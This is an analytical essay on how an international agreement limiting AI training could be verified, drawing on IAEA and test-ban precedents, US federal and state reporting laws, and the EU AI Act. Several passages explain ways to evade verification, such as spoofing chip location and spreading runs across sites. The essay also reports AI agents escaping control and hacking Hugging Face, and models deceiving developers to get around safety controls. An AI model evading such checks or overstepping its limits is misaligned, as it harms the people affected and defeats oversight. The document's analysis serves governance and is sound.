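# Existing AI data sources and what treaty verification would need from them

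## What verifying an AI agreement requires from data

Verification, in arms control, means establishing whether a state is keeping to an agreement, with evidence that the other parties accept. Governments have built large institutions to verify nuclear agreements. They have not yet signed a treaty that limits the training of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but several research groups have worked out in some detail how states could verify one. Two rivals may both prefer that neither races ahead, but neither will hold back while it cannot see what the other is doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. It also describes how new ways of verifying missiles, late in the Cold War, made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

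Some of the data needed to verify an AI agreement would have to come from inspectors and from devices that engineers have yet to build. Companies already file reports under national laws, researchers keep databases of AI accidents, and analysts count data centres from satellite images. Whether these existing sources could support verification depends on what a verifier needs to know.

### Why the proposals count computation

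AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", which comes from chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that sit in buildings and draw electricity. A single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Most proposals for verification therefore start with chips.

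The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model, usually given as a power of ten in FLOP. Sites hold different kinds of chip, so analysts convert each site's capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would match its peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic.

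A rough calculation connects these units. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. Suppose a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice. Then 10,000 chips deliver about 7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP keeps them busy for about 145 days. With 100,000 chips the same run takes about two weeks. (In 16-bit arithmetic, which is also common in training, these times roughly double.)

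Governments would worry about what a model can do, and training compute is only a proxy for that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) uses training compute and acknowledges that it is a proxy. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from a smaller training run, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model in one year may miss some a few years later.

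### The reference agreement

Data sources have to be judged against a specific treaty. Under the reference agreement used here, states must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and undeclared runs above that amount are forbidden. A declaration is a formal statement by a state or company of what it has or does, such as its chips, sites or training runs. The agreement is modeled on a US–China case that Daley set out in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, in August 2026.

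The agreement sets no caps, so a state may train a model of any size if it announces the run and accepts monitoring. This gives each side warning of the other's training runs. In Daley's version, national law requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat receives a narrow selection of these records, compares it with chip inventories and other monitoring, and asks for managed access when something looks wrong. The two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be.

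Daley calls this a deliberately demanding case. It assumes that both governments value mutual warning, which may not be true, since a government that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to value it. A working version would also need cooperation from other countries that host chips and cloud services. Daley also worries that the records that reassure one side may help it spy on the other, which is a question of how to design the monitoring.

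Checking the reference agreement involves two different jobs, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats separately. The first is to confirm that the declared uses of compute are what the developer claims, meaning that the model came out of the run described and its test results are genuine. The second is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, which requires a verifier to account for the activity of every known data centre and to rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. Nuclear inspectors call the first correctness (whether what a party declared is true) and the second completeness (whether it declared everything it should have). Completeness is harder to verify because it amounts to proving that something does not exist.

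Both jobs draw on the same facts:

- where the chips are, and how many there are;
- what their owners use them for;
- which models exist, and what they can do;
- what has gone wrong with AI systems in use.

MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report lists the chips, their use and the abilities of the models as things verification needs data on. Verification also needs data on incidents. If investigators trace an accident or a crime to a powerful model that no one declared, they have evidence of an undeclared run. If serious incidents keep coming from models below the threshold, the threshold is probably too high.

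### What a verifier could establish today

Locating chips is relatively easy when inspectors have access to data centres. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start almost immediately by visiting the data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Locating chips remotely requires better hardware. A chip could reply to signals from servers in several countries, and the delay in each reply would show roughly where the chip is. But the chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and a capable government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be anywhere.

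Scher and Thiergart would also rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to detect and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Both problems matter for satellite-based counts, which start from the buildings. Harack and colleagues give satellite images and intelligence a modest role, which is to show a state the broad outline of another's activities, such as its investments in computing and power.

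Verifying what the chips are doing is much harder. The Oxford team's table of possible agreements lists rules on data centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That effort would go into special-purpose monitoring hardware inside data centres and a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where private computations could run without revealing their contents.

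The main proposed method is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and the verifier re-runs a sample of those jobs on trusted machines to check that the register is accurate. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run. On the figures above, a site with 10,000 H100s has 3.65 million chip-days in a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 1.45 million of them. The operator therefore has to account for roughly 60 per cent of the site's chip-days to rule out such a run there. If ten such sites pool their chips, each needs to hide only about 4 per cent of its chip-days, so the accounting has to cover more than 96 per cent at every site. As distributed training improves, a verifier can tolerate less unexplained chip time.

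One shortcut that Scher and Thiergart favor is limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow to take part in a large training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, though it too needs physical access. They are less hopeful about guessing a chip's workload from outside measurements such as power draw, at least when a government is trying to disguise it.

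Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical and use security features built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. States could set up the people-based layers with fairly little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would perform, since that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information, which make up much of the data that exists today, as less robust supplements to the six layers.

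Verifying models and their abilities is partly a security problem and partly a scientific one. Two parties could run an evaluation inside a protected area of a chip that executes only code both have approved, so that neither sees the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this soon but doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. Even a perfectly secure test would depend on the quality of its questions, and AI abilities are still outpacing evaluators' means of testing them, according to MIRI's 2026 summary.

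The UN Scientific Advisory Board seems more optimistic. It lists the amount of compute, its split between training and use, its location, and compliance with safety protocols as verifiable today or in the near future. I think the difference comes mostly from their assumptions, because the board counts audits that require "some access and trust", while the Oxford team deliberately assumes secretive military and intelligence users. The board reports that experts disagree about hardware. Optimists expect a scheme to be ready for production in two years at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think one is impossible.

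The board also describes a scheme, similar to the reference agreement, in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large run and the compute provider checks the notification before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible.

Without inspectors or new hardware, existing filings, databases and images can reveal little about what the chips are doing. They may be more useful for finding omissions from a declaration. Nuclear safeguards already use outside information for this purpose.

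### How the IAEA checks a declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, it uses three kinds of information: what the state provides, what the agency collects in the field and at headquarters, and other relevant information, including open sources and material from third parties. The agency reviews whether a state's declarations agree with each other and with what the agency has collected. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviewed 24 of the agency's tools to see which could be used for AI, and credits this cross-checking with making the whole system work.

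The operator of a nuclear facility counts and measures all the nuclear material on site and submits an itemised list giving the material's type, quantity, exact location and physical form, and any change since the last report. The agency uses the list to calculate how much material should be there and compares the result with what its inspectors measure. A discrepancy may mean a loss or a diversion. Krawec outlines an AI counterpart, a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, but rates its feasibility as low for now because no body has the power to demand one. Yet the reference agreement would need this inventory first. Her most practical proposal is a public database of open-source information on AI.

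Inspectors can verify everything on an inventory and still miss a building that is not on it. The IAEA learned this in 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection. During the 1990s the agency stopped judging each facility separately and began to assess a state's nuclear programme as a whole. States can also sign an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more locations.

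Where that protocol is in force, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. *IAEA Safeguards System Implementing the State Level Concept* defines the standard as sufficiently high confidence in both the correctness and the completeness of the state's declarations. By the IAEA's count, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol in 2024. The agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them, and for 61 it could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use. A 2026 statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, still gives 75, with the evaluation of 63 others under way. So an agency with inspectors, legal rights of access and decades of practice can confirm completeness for little more than half of the states that have given it the most access. This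 suggests that completeness would be hard to establish for AI from public data.

The IAEA is also slow by the standards of AI. It reports its conclusions to its Board of Governors once a year, according to its *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, and a developer could finish several large training runs in that time.

### How the test-ban network shares its data

Nuclear test bans are a better precedent for speed. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It established a worldwide network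 of sensors, the International Monitoring System (IMS), which built on years of trial data exchanges between scientists.

The complete network consists of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to *The International Monitoring System* by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. Its 170 seismic stations detect shock waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 radionuclide stations detect radioactive particles and gases. The network combines these methods because shock and sound waves show where and when something exploded but don't reliably show whether it was nuclear. Radioactive traces can show that it was nuclear, but not where it happened. At the end of 2025, 293 stations and 14 laboratories had passed certification, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report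 2025* (2026).

Every station digitally signs its data, and tamper detectors protect the equipment. A dedicated communications network carries the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The CTBTO's *International Data Centre* sets out the timetable for analysis. Software produces lists of events for member states one, four and six hours after an event, and human analysts issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. Radioactive traces take longer because the wind may need days or weeks to carry them to a station. A reviewed report follows about three days after the station takes its sample. According to the CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime*, member states had the location, magnitude, time and depth of North Korea's declared tests within two hours. Member states can get all the raw data as well as the analysis, and they make the final judgement on a suspicious event.

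The network can detect an explosion equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield, according to its head, Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*. Below that limit, the data may not settle a dispute. The US official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026), in *В ОДВЗЯИ не подтвердили, что Китай испытывал ядерное оружие в 2020 году*, reports Floyd's reply that the stations had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, both far below the limit, and that the cause could not be determined from these data alone.

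All this happens under a treaty that is not in force. 44 named states must ratify it first, and 35 have done so, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The treaty requires the verification system to be ready on the day it takes effect, so in November 1996 the signatories created a Preparatory Commission to build the system and run it provisionally. They have funded the Commission ever since, with a budget of $139 million for 2025. They cannot yet order an on-site inspection or use the formal procedure for demanding an explanation, because those rights begin only when the treaty enters into force.

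The arrangement has held up surprisingly well, even after Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Floyd told Chernenko in an autumn 2026 interview, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, that Russia keeps the stations on its territory running and sends their data to Vienna. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities.

The IMS is a useful model for how an AI agreement could share data, but much less useful for how it could collect them. An underground explosion sends waves through the whole planet, and no state can stop them at its border. A training run gives off heat and draws power, but foreign sensors could not detect which model is being trained or how large the run is. Data collection under an AI agreement would therefore look more like the IAEA's, with declarations and on-site inspections.

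### Five tests for a data source

Both systems show, through their strengths and sometimes their gaps, what a data source needs for rivals to rely on it. Agreements oblige states to give the IAEA their inventory lists. The IAEA also runs a voluntary reporting scheme, which is useful, but a state can stop taking part when it has something to hide. A data source for the reference agreement therefore needs a legal mandate.

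The data must cover every party to the agreement. The IMS has stations in Russia, China and the United States, and the CTBTO certified another Chinese station in 2025. An AI data source that records American companies thoroughly and Chinese ones hardly at all would let China check the United States but not the reverse. The data must also be continuous, as it has been from Russia's stations. Continuity is uncertain for AI because much of the reporting depends on recent laws that a new government could repeal.

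How often verifiers need new data depends on the length of a training run, which is between two weeks and about five months by the estimate above. Monthly data would reveal many runs while they are still in progress. Yearly data would mostly show runs that had already ended.

Finally, the IAEA checks its streams of information against each other, and neighbouring IMS stations monitor much of the same area. *Putting the CTBT into practice* points out that this overlap helps guard against tampering, since data altered at one station to hide an event will conflict with data from the stations around it. Such comparisons are useful only if the sources are independent, and two databases that copy the same company press release are not.

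| Test | A source passes if... |
|---|---|
| Legal mandate | a law or binding agreement obliges whoever holds the facts to supply them, and a named authority can demand what is missing. |
| Coverage | it records Chinese and other non-Western developers, chips or sites about as fully as American and European ones. |
| Continuity | the data keep coming in comparable form after a change of government or the withdrawal of one participant. |
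| Timeliness | the facts reach the other parties before a large training run could finish, which means within weeks. |
| Independent cross-check | a second source covers the same fact without drawing on the first source or on the party under examination. |

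## United States: the lapsed federal compute rule and the state laws

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered much of what the reference agreement would have countries declare. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Since then the binding rules have come from US states, and they deal mostly with safety practices and accidents.

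### What the federal government asked for

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony to find out what American industry can supply for national defence. The Commerce Department explained how the law applied to AI in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could develop the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure.

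The order required the department to impose two reporting duties. A company developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health, had to report on the model's training and testing. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that also handles export controls, started with a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. It collected information from them in confidence, so developers have reported to the federal government at least once. In September 2024, BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies, and possibly none, were above its thresholds.

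The proposed rule would have turned the survey into a quarterly routine. It applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organisations set up under American law (including their foreign branches), and to anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS if they were doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- running a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
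- acquiring, building or coming to possess a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second, whose machines have network links faster than 300 gigabits a second.

The notification would have been a short email, due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. It would have had 14 days to fix incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this in writing for seven more quarters. That requirement would have been useful to a verifier, because a company hiding a new run during that time would have had to make a false statement to the government instead of just staying silent.

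BIS would have asked companies what training they had under way or planned, and how they protected it from theft and sabotage. It would also have asked who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and what red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model do something dangerous) had found. Its red-teaming interests were biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models that can copy themselves. The rule's topics all concern models, but the order behind it also covered the location and computing power of each cluster.

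The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second was high, equal to the 8-bit peak of about 50,000 H100s. A site with 40,000 would have stayed under the threshold, although at 40 per cent utilisation it could have finished a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. The developer would still have had to report the run, but if it didn't, BIS would have had no report from the site's owner to make it suspicious. Two halls joined at less than 300 gigabits a second would also have counted as separate clusters, even if they were training the same model.

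### From a mandatory survey to a voluntary accord

BIS took comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the quarterly reports never began. If the rule had taken effect at the end of 2024, companies would have sent their first notifications on 15 January, five days before the revocation.

Congress has not replaced the lapsed federal compute rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI. Another president could require the reports again under the Defense Production Act if Congress keeps the Act in force.

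On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles under which the companies voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls".

*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire by a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), explains why nobody could verify the pact. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for security risks. When it makes a company accept conditions, the law requires them to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, so its lawyers write "will" or "shall". The pact's signatories merely "believe" that each company "should"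 implement four layers of controls and audits. A company that implements none of them has not broken a commitment, because it only stated an opinion. The word "will" appears once, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so an inspector could check little beyond whether those meetings took place.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the federal rule. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

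According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these larger developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and review it every year. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, its limits and the results of safety assessments. Every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A developer may propose a different schedule to the office in writing, as long as it is reasonable.

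All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must disclose it within 24 hours. Large developers that fail to report, or that lie about their compliance, face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A catastrophic risk is one on the scale of 50 deaths, a chemical or biological weapon, or a billion dollars of damage. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar, and supporters of tighter regulation want it lowered to cover incidents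 like the summer's hacks by AI agents.

For the reference agreement, the larger problem is that SB 53 requires no notice of a training run. A developer could train a very large model, keep it for internal use, and tell the state about it only in a quarterly risk summary. Nor does the law ask where the developer's chips are. The federal proposal and SB 53 overlap surprisingly little:

| Fact | Federal order and proposed rule | California's SB 53 |
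|---|---|---|
| Planned training run above 10^26 operations | Notice up to six months ahead | No notice |
| Location and power of large clusters | Yes, above 10^20 operations a second | No |
| Safety test results | To BIS, in confidence | In a public report before release |
| Risks of models in internal use | Through BIS's questions | Confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Only if BIS asked | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |

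New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, is the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

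California has moved towards audits more slowly. In 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Jefferson Public Radio notes that neither law requires developers to hire an outside evaluator.

### What California has received

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal where developers and the public can file incident reports, and developers can also file their risk summaries. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes both kinds of filing as confidential. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, and that the versions sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted.

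The office's first annual public report summarizing the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state listing *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The listing shows no reports filed so far. California therefore did not have to publish even a count of incidents during the law's first year.

A lawsuit gives a rough idea of how much companies leave out when they decide for themselves what to disclose. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026 and sued it on 16 November. According to *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (IBTimes UK), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. If so, it had made about a third of them public. *California is suing OpenAI over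 its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) also reports Bonta's claim that the company failed to provide details on dozens of incidents.

No court has tested these figures, and losing control of an agent does not mean it successfully attacked anyone. The complaint also compares public statements with what OpenAI told investigators, so it doesn't show what the company filed through the state's portal. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had investigated the problem openly and that every major lab has the same problem.

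Bonta sued for public nuisance and unfair competition. SB 53 may not have helped him much, because an agent that breaks into a website without injuring anyone is probably not a critical safety incident under that law. OpenAI itself had asked for a broader law in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security.

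A panel convened by Governor Newsom published recommendations on 18 November that California set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals, including cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

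Another item on the list would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Of the state proposals, this comes closest to the old federal rule, and it would help a verifier. But it covers only one use of chips, so it would not reveal an ordinary training run.

### Attempts to override the states

The industry and the White House want a single national standard and have tried several ways to get one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

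The White House followed in March 2026 with an outline for legislation. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws. None of these is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws without Congress.

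States can also weaken their laws before a court rules. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which is broader than the laws on frontier models. In May 2026, before the suits were decided, Colorado's governor signed a replacement that requires less testing. Whether or not the lawsuits caused the change, a data source that depended on the original law would have lost some of its contents.

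The most serious attempt to override state AI laws is a House bill. A June draft would have overridden them for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers who train models above 10^26 operations, and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reports. The word "new" suggests that existing duties might have survived, but California could not have shortened its deadline to 48 hours.

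Then Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan has since outlined a version in which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and that Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is too few to overcome a filibuster or a presidential veto, so a federal reporting law before 2029 would need some Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

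Congress and the states may be able to reach a deal. On 22 November the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress for a framework in which the federal government oversees risks of national and international scope and states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under that division, reports of large training runs would go to the federal government, where a treaty would also need them.

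### How the American sources do on the five tests

**Legal mandate.** The federal order had a strong legal mandate, but it has lapsed. BIS could demand answers and send back incomplete ones, and the Defense Production Act allows inspections of premises, a power a treaty inspectorate would want. SB 53 is also binding, but it collects few of the facts the reference agreement needs. The accord has no legal mandate.

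The federal rule would have applied to a Chinese company's American subsidiary but not to its laboratories in China. SB 53 does not define a developer by nationality, but California probably could not force a laboratory in Hangzhou to file reports. This gap matters less under the reference agreement, because each government would collect declarations at home and exchange them. The United States could supply its half, but China would have to build a matching system.

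American export licences provide some information about Chinese computing power. Lau and colleagues report that licensing records released by a House committee chairman in November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, so a verifier who counted approvals as installed chips would have overcounted by hundreds of thousands. Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, the chip that Washington had agreed to let it sell. Licences show only what a company may buy, and they don't cover smuggled or Chinese-made chips.

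**Continuity.** The federal system failed on this point. A new president ended it on his first day, and it left behind one confidential survey. By comparison, Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty but still sends data from its stations to Vienna. Legal form explains part of the difference. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and an agency can drop a proposed rule. If BIS had finished the rule, repealing it would normally have required a new rulemaking with public comment, and repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature.

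SB 53 is a statute, and it has so far outlasted a hostile administration in Washington. It has not yet faced a real change of government in California. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, is a Democrat like Newsom and has promised to act quickly on the panel's recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The law can also adapt to federal action, because the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's.

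The federal rule, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so reporting could move from the states to the federal government and still cover much the same developers. That would make the data comparable from year to year.

Other governments have probably noticed how much American policy depends on who wins the next election. They would find a U.S. promise to keep sending reports more convincing if Congress had written the reporting requirement into law and funded an office to run it.

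**Timeliness.** Six months' notice would have revealed most large runs before they started, assuming that companies plan such expensive projects well in advance. But a company that decided on a run at short notice could have finished it before having to report it. For example, a developer with 100,000 H100s could have decided on a run the day after the April deadline, finished it by early May, and reported it in mid-July, about ten weeks later. A treaty could close this gap by requiring notice before any run begins.

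Verification also requires sending the facts to the other treaty parties, which would be difficult for a state office. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the text on Counsel Stack. They must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The law does not list foreign governments or international bodies as recipients. The US Constitution also bars states from making treaties, and from making binding agreements with foreign powers unless Congress consents. A lawful transfer would therefore probably go through the federal government, which could authorise it by treaty or statute.

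The federal government had a more direct way to disclose its survey data. The Defense Production Act forbids disclosing confidential information unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. A president who wanted to see China's declarations might argue that sharing American ones met this condition. No president has tried this with AI data, and companies would very likely object.

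**Independent cross-check.** SB 53 provides only weak independent checks on what companies report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way of verifying compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) gives a more hopeful account, in which the law trusts companies to disclose evidence and gives government bodies the means to verify it, though it adds that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The OpenAI case fits ARI's description better, since an investigation revealed the larger number of incidents.

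Auditors could improve on this if they were independent enough. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. The state's panel suggests that officials might assign the evaluations, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors.

The federal proposal included a better check. When a developer rented its computers, the developer would have reported the run and the cloud company would have reported the cluster, so BIS could have compared the two reports. That would have helped the American government catch a dishonest company. It would have done much less to reassure China, which would have been relying on the American government for both reports.

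## European Union: notification and information powers under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to notify the AI Office when they know they are building a very large model. No American law now requires developers to notify a government of this. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its powers to demand information and fine developers took effect only on 2 August 2026, so there are still few examples of their use.

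### How a model comes to the Commission's attention

The Act's basic category is the general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. The heavier duties apply only to the most capable of these models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

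The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one. On the earlier figures, 10,000 H100s would reach it in about two weeks and 100,000 in a day and a half. A lower threshold also takes longer to go out of date as algorithms improve. The Commission is reviewing the threshold and may change it.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The second condition matters more because a developer with 100,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP on the second day of a 10^26 run, and could finish the run before two weeks were up. A company that sets aside that many chips knows roughly how large the run will be before it starts, so its two weeks should begin then. The Commission seems to agree, as it tells developers on its help site for the Act to notify it "when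 they know they are developing" one of the most advanced models.

The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. The European Commission requires developers to send it through EU SEND, a secure platform. Developers can argue that their model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The notification comes close to the declaration that the reference agreement needs, but Article 52 doesn't require the developer to state where it is training the model, on how many chips, or when the run will end.

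If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Unlike SB 53, the Act therefore has a way to deal with omissions, but the Commission first has to find out that the model exists.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so. Its page on Article 52 links to guidelines but not to a list, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) does not name any models. Even a complete list might omit some details, because the Commission must protect trade secrets when it publishes the list. The list would still be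 the easiest part of the system for another government to use, because anyone could compare it with a foreign state's declarations.

### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Annex XI requires that documentation to cover the computing resources and time used in training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A verifier would most want to compare these facts with a declaration.

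If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules. Access can include the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts them, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did.

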